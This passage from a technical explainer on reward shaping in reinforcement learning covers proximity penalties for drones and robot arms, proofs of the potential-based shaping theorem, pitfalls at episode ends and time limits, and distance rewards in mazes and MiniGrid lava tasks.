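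**Barrier-style term.** The formula in the table limits how fast the agent can approach an obstacle without penalty, and the limit falls as the clearance shrinks. It is 1.8 m/s at a clearance of 1 m, 0.2 m/s at 0.2 m, and zero at 0.1 m. Khatib had made the range of his field depend on speed and braking, and this term builds that dependence into the reward. It does not penalize flying alongside a wall at a steady distance of 0.2 m, which is helpful in a narrow corridor but less helpful where gusts of wind are likely. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) found that a term of this kind helped simulated drones at 3 and 5 m/s but slightly lowered their success at 7 and 9 m/s.

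The sign of an obstacle term is easy to get wrong. Sun and colleagues print their proximity term as a constant divided by the clearance, and state that their constants are positive unless otherwise noted. Taken literally, the formula rewards the drone for flying close to obstacles. Their barrier-style reward has a similar problem. Its first part is a penalty proportional to approach speed, as they describe, but its second part, as printed, is a bonus that keeps growing with clearance at any speed. A drone could collect this bonus by staying far from everything, including its target. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, so these are probably misprints, but anyone who copied the formulas into code would train the wrong behaviour.

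### Two pillars the arm could not see

Hao's robot-arm experiment, mentioned earlier for its progress term, was designed to compare a collision penalty with a proximity penalty. The simulated arm had to bring its hand to a target behind two upright pillars, each 30 mm in radius. Every straight line from the start to a target ran through at least one pillar. The policy received the position and speed of the hand and the position of the target, but nothing about the pillars. The pillars stood in nearly the same place in every attempt, drifting by up to 15 mm, so the arm could learn roughly where they were, but it could not detect a change in their size.

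Hao trained the arm with 30 mm pillars and then tested it with pillars of up to 55 mm. The full reward included a proximity penalty that Hao derived from an artificial potential field. Whenever the hand came within 80 mm of a pillar's surface, the penalty for that pillar was 1.5 × ((80 − ρ)/80)² per step, where ρ is the clearance in millimetres. Every version of the reward also subtracted 0.05 at every step and a further amount, normally 0.2, for each step spent inside a pillar.

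The table gives the average clearance at the closest point of the path and the rate of safe success, which is the share of attempts in which the hand reached the target without touching a pillar. The first two rows average 30 training runs with different random seeds, and the last two average 10.

| Reward | Clearance, 30 mm pillars | Safe success, 30 mm | Safe success, 40 mm | Safe success, 55 mm | Runs with at least 50% safe success at 55 mm |
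|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With field term | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% | 30 of 30 |
| Without it | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% | 1 of 30 |
| Without it, collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% | 1 of 10 |
| Without it, collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% | 2 of 10 |

With pillars of the size used in training, the field made no significant difference to safe success. Testing only that size would have made the two policies look equally safe. The arm cannot sense the pillars, so it follows the same path whatever their size, and each extra millimetre of radius reduces the clearance by a millimetre. The arm trained with the field still has 22.9 mm of clearance at the largest size. The arm trained without it has none left, on average, at a radius of about 40 mm.

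The field also raises the total penalty inside a pillar from 0.2 to 1.7 per step, because it adds its full 1.5 to the collision penalty. This increase probably did not produce the margin, because only one or two runs in ten kept a useful margin when the collision penalty was raised to 5 or 10 per step. Hao did not test penalties above 10, so a larger value might work better, although it might also outweigh the reward for reaching the target.

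A second control removed the field but kept a penalty for rising above the pillars. It had a clearance of 8.4 mm and a safe success rate of 7.5% at the largest size, so the margin comes from the part of the reward that varies with clearance.

The size of the margin depends on how the penalty changes with distance. A step 10 mm from a pillar incurs a penalty of about 1.15, and one 48 mm away incurs 0.24. Moving out from 10 mm to 48 mm reduces the penalty by about 0.9 per step, which easily makes up for a slightly longer path. Moving from 48 mm to 80 mm would reduce it by only another 0.24, so the arm settles well inside the 80 mm zone.

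The field probably also kept most of the arms out of the gap between the pillars. Halfway between the pillars, the clearance is only 32 mm on each side, and the two penalties add up to about 1.09 per step. An average clearance of 47.9 mm doesn't fit well with a path through the middle.

The field was still needed when the policy was given the pillars' positions and clearances. In 20 further runs for each reward, the policy hit a pillar in 83.1% of attempts at the largest size without the field, compared with at most 1.2% with it. Hao suggests that a penalty of 0.2 was too small to make a detour worthwhile, even with this information. Two other learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, gave similar results when the pillars were hidden. Safe success at the largest size was about 85% with the field and 5% or less without it.

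These percentages depend on an unusual feature of the simulation, which lets the hand pass straight through a pillar and carry on to the target. In early trials, Hao ended the episode on contact, and the arm without the field then collided in every attempt during training. Letting the episode continue made a comparison possible, but it also meant that the arm lost little by hitting a pillar, which accounts for some of the steep fall in safe success. The collision check also covers only the hand, not the rest of the arm. The experiment is good evidence that a proximity penalty creates a margin where a collision penalty often does not, but we cannot use it to predict how often a real arm would hit something.

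### What the margin costs

The arm trained with the field took a path of 0.57 m on average, about 19% longer than the 0.48 m path without it. At the end of training, it also reached the target less often, in 93.5% of attempts compared with 99.0% without the field. The targets it missed were mostly at the far edge of the area, and Hao did not establish why.

The margin also does not adapt to the size of the pillars. The arm hit a pillar in 0.9% of attempts at a radius of 50 mm and in 5.3% at 55 mm, as the larger pillars took up the fixed margin. For comparison, Hao ran a controller of Khatib's type that had access to the pillars' positions and size. It never collided and kept its clearance near 49 mm at every size, but its paths were more than twice as long and it reached only 90% of the targets. It missed the same share with the repulsion switched off, so the pillars did not cause the misses.

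The designer must choose the field's strength, and Hao's tests suggest that the useful range is fairly narrow. Halving the field's weight reduced the clearance to 25 mm and safe success at the largest size to about 52%. Doubling it increased the clearance to 68 mm and cut collisions at that size to 1.4%, but three of the ten arms hardly ever reached the target, and safe success fell to about 55% even with the pillars used in training. Hao counts only safe arrivals as successes because an arm can avoid every collision by staying away from the pillars and never reaching the target.

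### A deliberate change of the best policy

If the true reward is for reaching the target without a collision, passing a pillar at 10 mm is as good as passing it at 48 mm, and the shorter path is better if time matters. The field makes the wider path better. Hao intended this and calls the term "reward augmentation" to distinguish it from potential-based shaping, which does not change the best policy.

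Whether the change is an improvement depends on what the designer wants the arm to handle. If it will only meet 30 mm pillars, the field lengthens the path with no significant gain in safe success. But if the arm may meet larger pillars, it needs more room around them, which the original reward left out. The field adds that room, though the amount is a guess.

The same field could not have produced this margin if it had been used for potential-based shaping. With Φ set to minus the weighted field, the arm would lose about 1.15 in reward as it approached to a clearance of 10 mm and gain about 1.15 as it moved away. Apart from discounting, a close pass would be penalized no more than a wide one.

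*Zero-Shot, Safe and Time-Efficient UAV Navigation via Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2026) uses obstacle distances in this way. Its drone measures the distance to obstacles along nine laser beams, and the sum of the nine readings is part of Φ. The drone gains reward as the space ahead opens up and loses it as the space closes in. This can steer the drone away from obstacles early in training, before it has learned where they are. If the designer also wants the trained drone to stay far from obstacles, another part of the reward has to encourage that.

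## When does shaping leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A shaping reward never changes which policies are optimal if it has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before a move, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the agent's own discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved this for any function Φ of the state. Φ can be a good guide to the target, a poor one, or a list of random numbers. The best behaviour stays the same in each case, although the time the agent needs to find it may not.

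The theorem concerns a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the true reward R and the discount factor γ. If we replace R with R + F and keep everything else the same, exactly the same policies are optimal. When γ is below 1, Φ only has to be bounded. When γ = 1, every policy must also eventually reach a final state where rewards stop, and Φ must be 0 there.

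### A proof from the Bellman equation

Let Q\*(s, a) be the average return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation splits this value into the next reward and everything after it:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. Φ(s′) is the same whichever action comes next, so it can move inside the maximum:

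Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The expression Q\* − Φ now appears on both sides. Call it Q̂, and write F for the two potential terms that follow R:

Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. It has only one solution, so Q̂ is the optimal value function of that task. Shaping therefore subtracts the same number, Φ(s), from the value of every action in state s, so the best action does not change.

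On the wall grid, Φ is minus the Manhattan distance and γ = 0.9. At (2,3), where the agent faces the wall, Φ = −3, so shaping adds 3 to each action's value there.

| Action from (2,3) | Shaping reward for the move | Optimal value without shaping | Optimal value with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or down | −0.6 | 0.531 | 3.531 |
| Right, into the wall | 0.3 | 0.478 | 3.478 |
| Left, back to the start | −0.6 | 0.430 | 3.430 |

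The best moves bring an immediate loss, and bumping into the wall brings a small gain. But over the whole future, the actions rank in the same order as without shaping, with the same gaps between them.

The subtraction applies to any fixed policy, not only an optimal one, so a policy whose return is 0.05 below the best in the shaped task is also 0.05 below the best in the original. This matters because learning algorithms rarely find an exactly optimal policy.

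### A proof along a path

The theorem also follows from adding up the shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). Every later potential cancels in the same way, except the last. After N moves, the total is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

On the wall grid, Φ is −4 at the start and 0 at the target, so the discounted shaping rewards on any route to the target add up to exactly 4. On the eight-move route listed earlier, the shaping rewards are 1.3, −0.6, −0.5, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. They add up to 6.2 without discounting, and to 4 when multiplied by 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on.

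Even an agent that never arrives earns 4, because γᴺ shrinks to nothing as N grows.

| Behaviour from the start | Discounted shaping total | True return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight-move route | 4 | 0.478 | 4.478 |
| One step out and back, then the same route | 4 | 0.387 | 4.387 |
| One step to (2,3), then into the wall forever | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The step out and back earns 1.3 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.76, but it also delays the remaining 4 by two moves, which reduces its discounted value by exactly 0.76. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) warns against the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward. A loop can earn some, but it cannot raise the agent's total.

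The same arithmetic explains the 0.3 reward for bumping into the wall. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) splits F into the progress Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and a remainder, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). When Φ is negative, the remainder is a bonus at every step, and it grows with distance from the target. This bonus does no harm to the discounted objective, but it makes a training log misleading if the log adds up rewards without discounting. After 100 moves, the agent at the wall has collected 31 points of shaping reward, while the agent that reached the target has collected 6.2.

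The path proof covers slightly more cases than the Bellman proof. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the original theorem concerns policies that respond to the full state, while their agent sees only a few cells around it. The total shaping reward along a path doesn't depend on how the agent chose its moves, so the ranking of policies stays the same even when the agent has a limited view.

### Why no other form is safe in every environment

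Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give the precise form for tasks with several agents. If the shaping reward is not potential-based, it may change the solution for some combination of transition probabilities and true reward.

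The proofs construct such a case, and a small example shows the idea. Suppose an agent is 2 m from its final position. One action takes it straight there, and another takes it there via a point 3 m away. With Φ equal to minus the distance and γ = 0.9, the total discounted shaping reward is 2 for the direct way and (2 − 2.7) + 0.9 × 3 = 2 for the detour. One-sided progress, which rewards approaches and ignores retreats, gives 2 for the direct way and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for the detour. Now let the true reward be 0.35 for the direct way and 0 for the detour. The direct way is better, but an agent trained with one-sided progress prefers the detour, by 2.7 to 2.35.

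Any shaping rule outside the potential-based family rewards some pair of routes unequally in this way, or rewards two actions differently when they have the same result. Someone who knows the rule can then design a true reward for which the shaping changes the best behaviour.

Other shaping rewards can also be harmless. On the wall grid, a bonus of 0.1 for every move leaves the shortest routes optimal. Collecting the bonus forever becomes better than reaching the target only when the bonus is above 1/9. If the target were worth 0.5 instead of 1, a bonus of 0.1 would be enough to cause this. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more general example: a shaping reward is harmless if its average over the possible next states is the same whatever the agent does. Checking this requires knowing the transition probabilities.

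*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies of one known environment. The designer can assign a new value to each state, as long as the new rewards make the optimal actions achieve exactly that value on average and all other actions achieve less. This allows far more freedom than potential-based shaping, but to use it the designer has to know which actions are optimal, which leaves little for the agent to learn.

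A reward written without such knowledge is not guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged, even if it looks modest. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* claims no such guarantee for its generated rewards, which leave out the discount correction and may include penalties for stagnation. It also notes that a milestone bonus can change the preferred route even when the agent receives it only once. On the wall grid, a bonus for the first visit to the gap at (3,1) would make the nine routes above the wall suboptimal.

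### The potential at the end of an episode

The only term in the path total that depends on what the agent does is γᴺΦ(s_N), the discounted potential of the last state. If the episode can end in several places, the agent can gain by ending in one with a high potential.

Grześ illustrates this with two final states. The first gives a true reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The second gives no true reward but has a potential of 1,000. From a state with Φ = 0, entering the first earns a shaped reward of 100 + 10γ, and entering the second earns 1,000γ. The agent therefore prefers the second state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

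The remedy is to set Φ to 0 in every terminal state. Grześ had earlier proposed, in his doctoral thesis, setting the shaping reward to 0 on the final move, but this only shifts the problem to the states just before the end. His conference slides contrast that version with the condition in the 1999 paper, which concerned moves out of a goal state. No agent ever makes such a move, so the potential that matters is the one the agent receives on entering the goal state.

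Minus the distance is already 0 at the target, so a designer who uses it as the potential may never notice the rule that Φ must be 0 wherever an episode ends. This causes trouble when episodes can also end away from the target. Suppose that hitting the wall ended the episode on the grid, and that the designer used Φ = 10 − d, where d is the Manhattan distance, to keep the potentials positive. An agent that walks to (2,3) and crashes on its second move ends with a potential of 7, which is discounted to 0.81 × 7 = 5.67. The eight-move route ends with a potential of 10, discounted to 4.30, plus the true reward of 0.478. Crashing therefore scores almost 0.9 higher. With Φ = 0 after a crash and at the target, the two shaping totals are equal, so the routes differ only in true reward.

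Under this rule, when Φ is negative, entering any terminal state, even a fatal one, gives the agent an immediate gain. This does not change the best behaviour, but it increased the number of deaths early in training in an experiment described in the next section.

### Time limits

Most training programs also stop an episode after a fixed number of moves, wherever the agent is. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the potential left over at the end then depends on the policy, so maximising the shaped return is no longer the same as maximising the true return.

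This example uses the wall grid with Φ = 10 − d again, sets Φ = 0 at the target, and stops each episode after 20 moves. An agent that waits at (5,2), one step from the target, finishes with a potential of 9, which is worth 1.09 after discounting. Arriving is worth only 0.478. Waiting beside the target is better for any limit from 8 to 27 moves. With longer limits, discounting makes the final potential worth less than arriving.

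There are two consistent ways to handle the cut-off. Grześ sets Φ to 0 wherever an episode stops, even if the same state keeps its usual potential when the agent passes through it in other episodes. This suits a learner that treats the time limit as a real end. If the time limit is part of the task, the state should also include the time left, because otherwise situations that look identical can have different values.

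Other learners treat the cut-off as an interruption and use their own estimate of the last state's value in place of the missing future rewards, which is called *bootstrapping*. These learners should keep the ordinary potential at the cut-off. In the shaped task, their estimate is the state's value in the original task minus Φ(s′). Once discounted, the −Φ(s′) cancels the γΦ(s′) in the last shaping reward. Setting Φ to 0 at the cut-off would leave an error of −γΦ(s′). Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential at their limit of 324 moves. Even without the cancellation, discounting over 324 moves with γ = 0.99 would reduce the leftover term to at most about 4% of the largest potential.

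Some researchers give up the guarantee on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that with Φ = 0 at every ending, an attempt that almost reaches the goal gets the same return as one that makes no progress. Its method therefore does not set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. This strengthens the effect of shaping on learning but may change which behaviour is optimal.

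### The discount factor in the shaping reward

The cancellation also depends on using the same γ in the shaping reward as in the return. Many designers leave γ out of the shaping reward and use the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the signed progress described earlier. When Φ is minus the distance to the target, this equals correct shaping plus a penalty of (1 − γ)d′ for every move, where d′ is the new distance, so the agent is penalised slightly for being far from the target.

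With γ = 0.9, signed progress favours one of two equally long routes. Both take eight moves, but the listed route along the wall collects a discounted total of 2.28 in signed progress, while the route through the corner (1,1) collects 1.90. A designer may not mind that, but with γ = 0.7 the agent does better by never reaching the target. Walking to (2,3), at the wall, and standing there forever returns 1, while the listed route returns only 0.84, even with the true reward included. The route is penalised early for backing away from the wall, and the later rewards are discounted too much to make up for it. If the shaping reward also uses the discount factor 0.7, the route returns 4.08 and standing at the wall returns 4, so the route is better.

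Standing at the wall, earlier an example of stalled learning, is now the optimum.

### Shaping as a first guess

For one family of algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the initial value estimates, for better or worse. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After every move, it shifts one entry toward the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives potential-based shaping with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to each entry for state s. Given the same experience, both learners change their table entries by the same amounts.

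The first move on the wall grid shows why. Both learners step from (1,3) to (2,3). The shaped learner has zeros in its table and receives a reward of 1.3, so its error is 1.3. The other learner receives no reward, but its table holds −4 for the start and −3 for the new cell, so its error is 0.9 × (−3) − (−4), which is also 1.3. Wiewiora proves by induction that the errors also agree after every later move.

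The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any learner that chooses by comparing the actions' values will therefore behave the same way with either table. This includes the usual rules, such as taking the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one otherwise. Wiewiora concludes that someone using a table can initialise it with Φ instead of shaping the reward. Shaping remains useful for learners that don't store their values in a table.

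The equivalence also helps explain why adding a constant to Φ can affect learning. With Φ = −d, the table's initial values are all below the optimal ones. At (2,3), bumping into the wall raises that move's estimate from −3 toward 0, while the untried moves stay at −3, so a learner that favours the move with the highest estimate keeps bumping into the wall. With Φ = 10 − d, the initial values are too high. Bumping into the wall lowers that move's estimate from its initial value of 7, and the learner soon tries another move. Wiewiora cites results for goal-reaching tasks in which initial values that were too low could require exponentially many moves before the learner first found the goal. In deterministic environments, initial values that are too high avoid this.

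The connection is weaker in neural networks, which have no separate entry for each state, so changing one estimate changes others. Bahrpeyma reports an experiment in which adding a constant to Φ measurably improved shaping in deep reinforcement learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried the same change on agents stuck in loops, but it did not stop the looping.

### Potentials that change during training

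A designer may want to improve Φ as training goes on, for instance when a robot discovers a wall that was missing from its map. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the optimum survives if each state's potential is the one that applied when the agent got there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrived in s′. The program must deduct on departure the same number it credited on arrival, so that the two still cancel. Suppose the program switches from straight-line to shortest-path distance while the agent is at (2,3), and the potential there drops from −3 to −7. If the program credited −3 on arrival and deducts −7 on departure, the agent gains 4 points for nothing.

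Devlin and Kudenko showed that the agent can settle even if the potential never does, contrary to what some researchers had thought, and tested agents with random potentials that kept changing. However, choosing the agent's initial values can't reproduce the effect of a changing potential, because those values are set before the changes happen. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to keep improving its potential throughout training.

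Shaping is harder to get right with replay, which many algorithms use to store past moves and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma notes that updating a stored shaping reward by recomputing only the arrival potential breaks the cancellation. If both potentials are recomputed with the current Φ, the shaping is valid for that moment, but the learner then faces a series of slightly different tasks, and the theorem does not establish how well it will learn under those changes. Bahrpeyma also cautions that when Φ depends on the learner's own estimates, the best behaviour in the original task does not automatically stay the same.

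Potentials that depend on the action need another correction. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that shaping then subtracts a different amount, Φ(s, a), from each action's value, so the agent has to add it back before comparing actions. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), one later method for converting arbitrary rewards into potential form can change the optimal policy. The researchers who found this fault proposed reducing the shaping reward to zero during training.

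With several learning agents, the guarantee is that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, as Lu and colleagues proved. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko add that shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

### No safety margin from a potential

The theorem also explains why Hao's field could not have produced a safety margin if it had been used as a potential. No potential can make keeping a margin optimal unless it is already optimal under the true reward.

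Suppose the designer lowers Φ by p in every cell that shares an edge with the wall. Entering such a cell then reduces the agent's reward by γp. Leaving it on the next move adds p, which is worth γp at the time of entry, so the two changes cancel. An agent that stays beside the wall instead recovers the penalty gradually, at (1 − γ)p per move. All eighteen shortest routes therefore remain equally good whether p is 0.1 or 1,000, whereas the direct penalty described earlier changed the best route.

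Khabibullaev and Dandekar make the same point about lava, which ends the episode in their grid world. Lowering Φ beside the lava neither changes the best policy nor guarantees safety. The potential must be 0 in the lava, so the shaping cannot penalise the step into it. Where a line of lava has only one opening, the lower potential in that opening also discourages the agent from entering it at first.

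If the true reward does ask for a margin, a potential can help the agent learn the wider path.

### Speed, training and the true reward

The theorem does not guarantee faster learning, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad Φ can slow learning without limit by steering exploration away from the useful part of the environment. On the wall grid, setting Φ to the positive distance would leave the shortest routes optimal but would at first reward the agent for walking away from the target.

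The theorem also does not limit what an agent does before it has learned. A drone trained with a valid potential can still crash a thousand times during training. In simulation these crashes waste some computing time, but on real hardware they may rule the method out.

Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistakes in the true reward. The reward on the wall grid counts only arrival, so a robot that scrapes along the wall for half its journey scores as well as one that keeps clear. If the designer meant to forbid scraping but left that out of the reward, no choice of Φ would fix the omission.

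## What happens when an obstacle blocks the direct line to the target?

When an obstacle stands between the agent and the target, the straight-line distance has a local minimum on the near side of the obstacle, where a learning agent can settle. On the wall grid, this minimum is at (2,3). The diagram shows each cell's Manhattan distance to the target on the left and its shortest-path distance on the right.

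```
      Manhattan               Shortest path
y=5   6  5  4  3  2           6  5  4  3  2
y=4   5  4  #  2  1           7  6  #  2  1
y=3   4  3  #  1  0           8  7  #  1  0
y=2   5  4  #  2  1           7  6  #  2  1
y=1   6  5  4  3  2           6  5  4  3  2
  x=  1  2  3  4  5           1  2  3  4  5
```

By Manhattan distance, (2,3) is 3 from the target and all three of its open neighbours are 4 away, so every move out of the cell looks like a mistake. By shortest-path distance, (2,3) is 7 from the target and the cells above and below it are 6 away. Shortest-path distance removes this trap without creating another, and it leaves no traps on any map where the agent can reach the target. If a cell is n moves from the target, the first move of a shortest route leads to a cell n − 1 moves away, so every cell has a closer neighbour.

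The next table gives the shaping reward for each move from (2,3), with Φ equal to minus the distance and γ = 0.9.

| Move from (2,3) | Manhattan distance | Shortest-path distance |
|---|---|---|
| Up or down | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| Right, into the wall | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Left, back to the start | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Both columns use potential-based shaping, so neither changes which policy is best. They differ in how far ahead the agent has to look. With the Manhattan distance, the agent must accept two losses in a row before it gains anything. With the shortest-path distance, the best moves also bring the largest immediate reward.

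Ng and colleagues pointed out that the optimal value function is an especially good potential. With it, the best moves from (2,3) have a shaped value of exactly 0, bumping into the wall has −0.053, and going back has −0.101, so the agent only needs to compare immediate rewards. On this grid, the optimal value of a cell n moves from the target is 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, so shortest-path distance ranks the cells in the same order as optimal value. Manhattan distance ranks the trap above the gap.

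### A maze that a distance reward never solved

In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) showed early on that a reward based on straight-line distance can fail badly. Their agent moved through a 10-by-10 maze in which exactly one path connected any two squares. It observed its own coordinates and the target's, but not the walls. After at most 50 steps, it received a single reward, which was 1 if it had reached the target and otherwise the negative of its final distance from the target.

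Reaching the target is still the best behaviour under this reward, but learning stalled in all five training runs. The agent learned to use a corridor at the top of the maze and never reached the target.

Methods that learn from the sparse reward did little better. Hindsight experience replay, which treats the end point of a failed attempt as if it had been the target, solved the maze in one run of five. A curiosity method, which rewards the agent for reaching situations that its model predicts badly, also solved it in one run of five.

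The same problem appeared in a task without walls. An agent moved around a 13 by 13 grid and switched pixels on or off to copy a picture, with the number of wrong pixels as the distance. Early in training, the agent switched pixels more or less at random and usually made the picture worse, so it soon learned never to switch a pixel. The task required no detour, since an agent can copy the picture without ever increasing the number of wrong pixels. A distance reward can therefore mislead an agent simply because the agent is still unskilled.

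### Sibling Rivalry

The repair that Trott and colleagues propose, Sibling Rivalry, needs no map. The agent makes two attempts with the same policy, start and target. Each attempt then treats the place where the other one ended as an *anti-goal*, a place to stay away from. An attempt that fails receives

min(0, −(distance to the target) + (distance to the anti-goal))

and an attempt that succeeds still receives 1.

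Suppose one attempt on the wall grid gets stuck at (2,3). The table gives the reward, calculated with Manhattan distance, for several places where the other attempt might end.

| Where the other attempt ends | Plain distance reward | With (2,3) as anti-goal |
|---|---|---|
| (2,3), the trap | −3 | −3 |
| (2,1), on the way to the gap | −5 | −3 |
| (3,1), in the gap | −4 | −1 |
| (4,1), past the wall | −3 | 0 |
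| (5,3), the target | 1 | 1 |

All ten cells to the left of the wall now score −3, so the agent no longer loses reward by leaving the trap. The gap scores higher than those ten cells, and the cells beyond the wall score higher still. If the agent learns to reach the target, the anti-goal becomes the target, so the two distances cancel and only the sparse reward remains.

The second part of the method selects which attempts the agent learns from. The agent always learns from the attempt that ended farther from the target. It learns from the closer one only if that attempt reached the target or the two ended within a chosen distance ε of each other. The closer attempt shows where ordinary training would take the policy, which early in training is usually somewhere the agent would get stuck.

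With Sibling Rivalry, the agent solved the maze in all five runs. The method also worked on the picture task and on a building task in Minecraft, where an agent with the plain distance reward stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 attempts.

However, the designer has to choose ε well. If it is too small, the agent discards useful progress and wanders. If it is too large, the agent settles in the top corridor again. In U-shaped mazes, the range of workable values shrank as the arms of the U grew longer, because almost every point on the way round was then farther from the target than the trap was. The method also needs complete attempts in pairs, which is easy in simulation and expensive on a robot. (The two starts don't have to match exactly. In the maze, the agent learned faster when they differed.)

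### Changing only the distance

The other remedy is to keep the reward but change how distance is measured. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, tried this with an agent that steers a ball through a maze. A reward based on straight-line distance had local optima, and its success depended heavily on the maze's layout. A reward based on the number of cells along the shortest path did better overall. But when only every third or fourth cell along the path carried a special reward, so that the agent had to cross several cells before its reward changed, standard algorithms again tended to settle on poor policies.

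None of these rewards was potential-based. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that in most such comparisons, the form of the reward could cause some of the difference. They therefore used exact potential-based shaping throughout and changed only the distance measure.

The experiments used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent starts in one corner of a 7 by 7 area and has to reach the opposite corner. A line of wall or lava with one opening crosses the area, and its position changes with every attempt. Stepping into lava ends the attempt without reward. The agent has no memory and sees only a window of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells. The reward calculation uses the map, which the agent never sees.

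The study has 160 training runs, ten for each combination of task, view and reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered the conditions, measures and statistical tests before each experiment. Their main measure is the area under the success curve, roughly the average success rate over all of training. It can range from 0, for an agent that never learns, to 1, for one that always succeeds.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
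|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one by 0.39 with the wide view and 0.34 with the narrow view. Both differences are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The shortest-path potential also beat no shaping, by 0.27 and 0.35, though the wide-view difference only just passes the usual significance threshold (p = 0.0499). Straight-line shaping did no better than no shaping, and on the wall task with the narrow view it did significantly worse.

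The shortest-path distance helped on the lava task because it leads the agent through the opening, which the unshaped agent had trouble finding. After an early phase of frequent deaths, most of the unshaped agent's failed attempts ran out of time, and 88% of those timeouts ended on the near side of the lava. On the wall task, the unshaped agent usually found the opening by itself, so the shortest-path distance helped little.

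### Why more agents died in the lava

During the first 500,000 steps with the wide view, 22.5% of attempts ended in lava without shaping, compared with 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. The increases come from the rule that the potential Φ must be 0 wherever an episode ends.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar set Φ to minus the distance to the goal, divided by the distance from the start. It is therefore −1 at the start and rises to 0 at the goal. A step into lava also leads to a potential of 0, so its shaping reward is

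γ × 0 − Φ(s) = −Φ(s)

which is positive. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earns 0.5, while the best possible step toward the goal earns about 0.12.

The straight-line trap adds to this. Suppose the start is (1,1), the goal is (7,7), and lava fills column 4 except for an opening at (4,2). The cell (3,7) is beside the lava, directly across from the goal. Its straight-line distance to the goal is 4 cells, compared with 8.5 from the start, so it seems more than halfway there. Both open neighbours are farther from the goal. An agent at (3,7) loses 0.01 by turning back toward the opening and gains 0.47 by stepping into the lava.

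The shortest route from (3,7) takes 14 moves, two more than from the start, so the shortest-path potential discourages the agent from going there. This probably explains why deaths increased less with this potential than with the straight-line one. With the narrow view, deaths rose from 18.7% without shaping to 43.0% with the shortest-path potential and 58.2% with the straight-line one. The shortest-path potential does not remove the immediate gain from stepping into lava.

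Dying is still never the best behaviour, but the agent needs accurate value estimates to recognise this. Its estimates start close to zero everywhere, so an immediate reward of 0.47 looks attractive.

Lowering the potential beside the lava did not help. The death rate was 56.3%, and the area under the success curve barely changed. The comparisons of death rates were exploratory, unlike the main tests, but the effect was in the direction expected from the proof.

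### Twenty failures and some unexplained loops

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested one-sided progress, using the same straight-line potential without the discount correction. None of the 20 runs learned either task.

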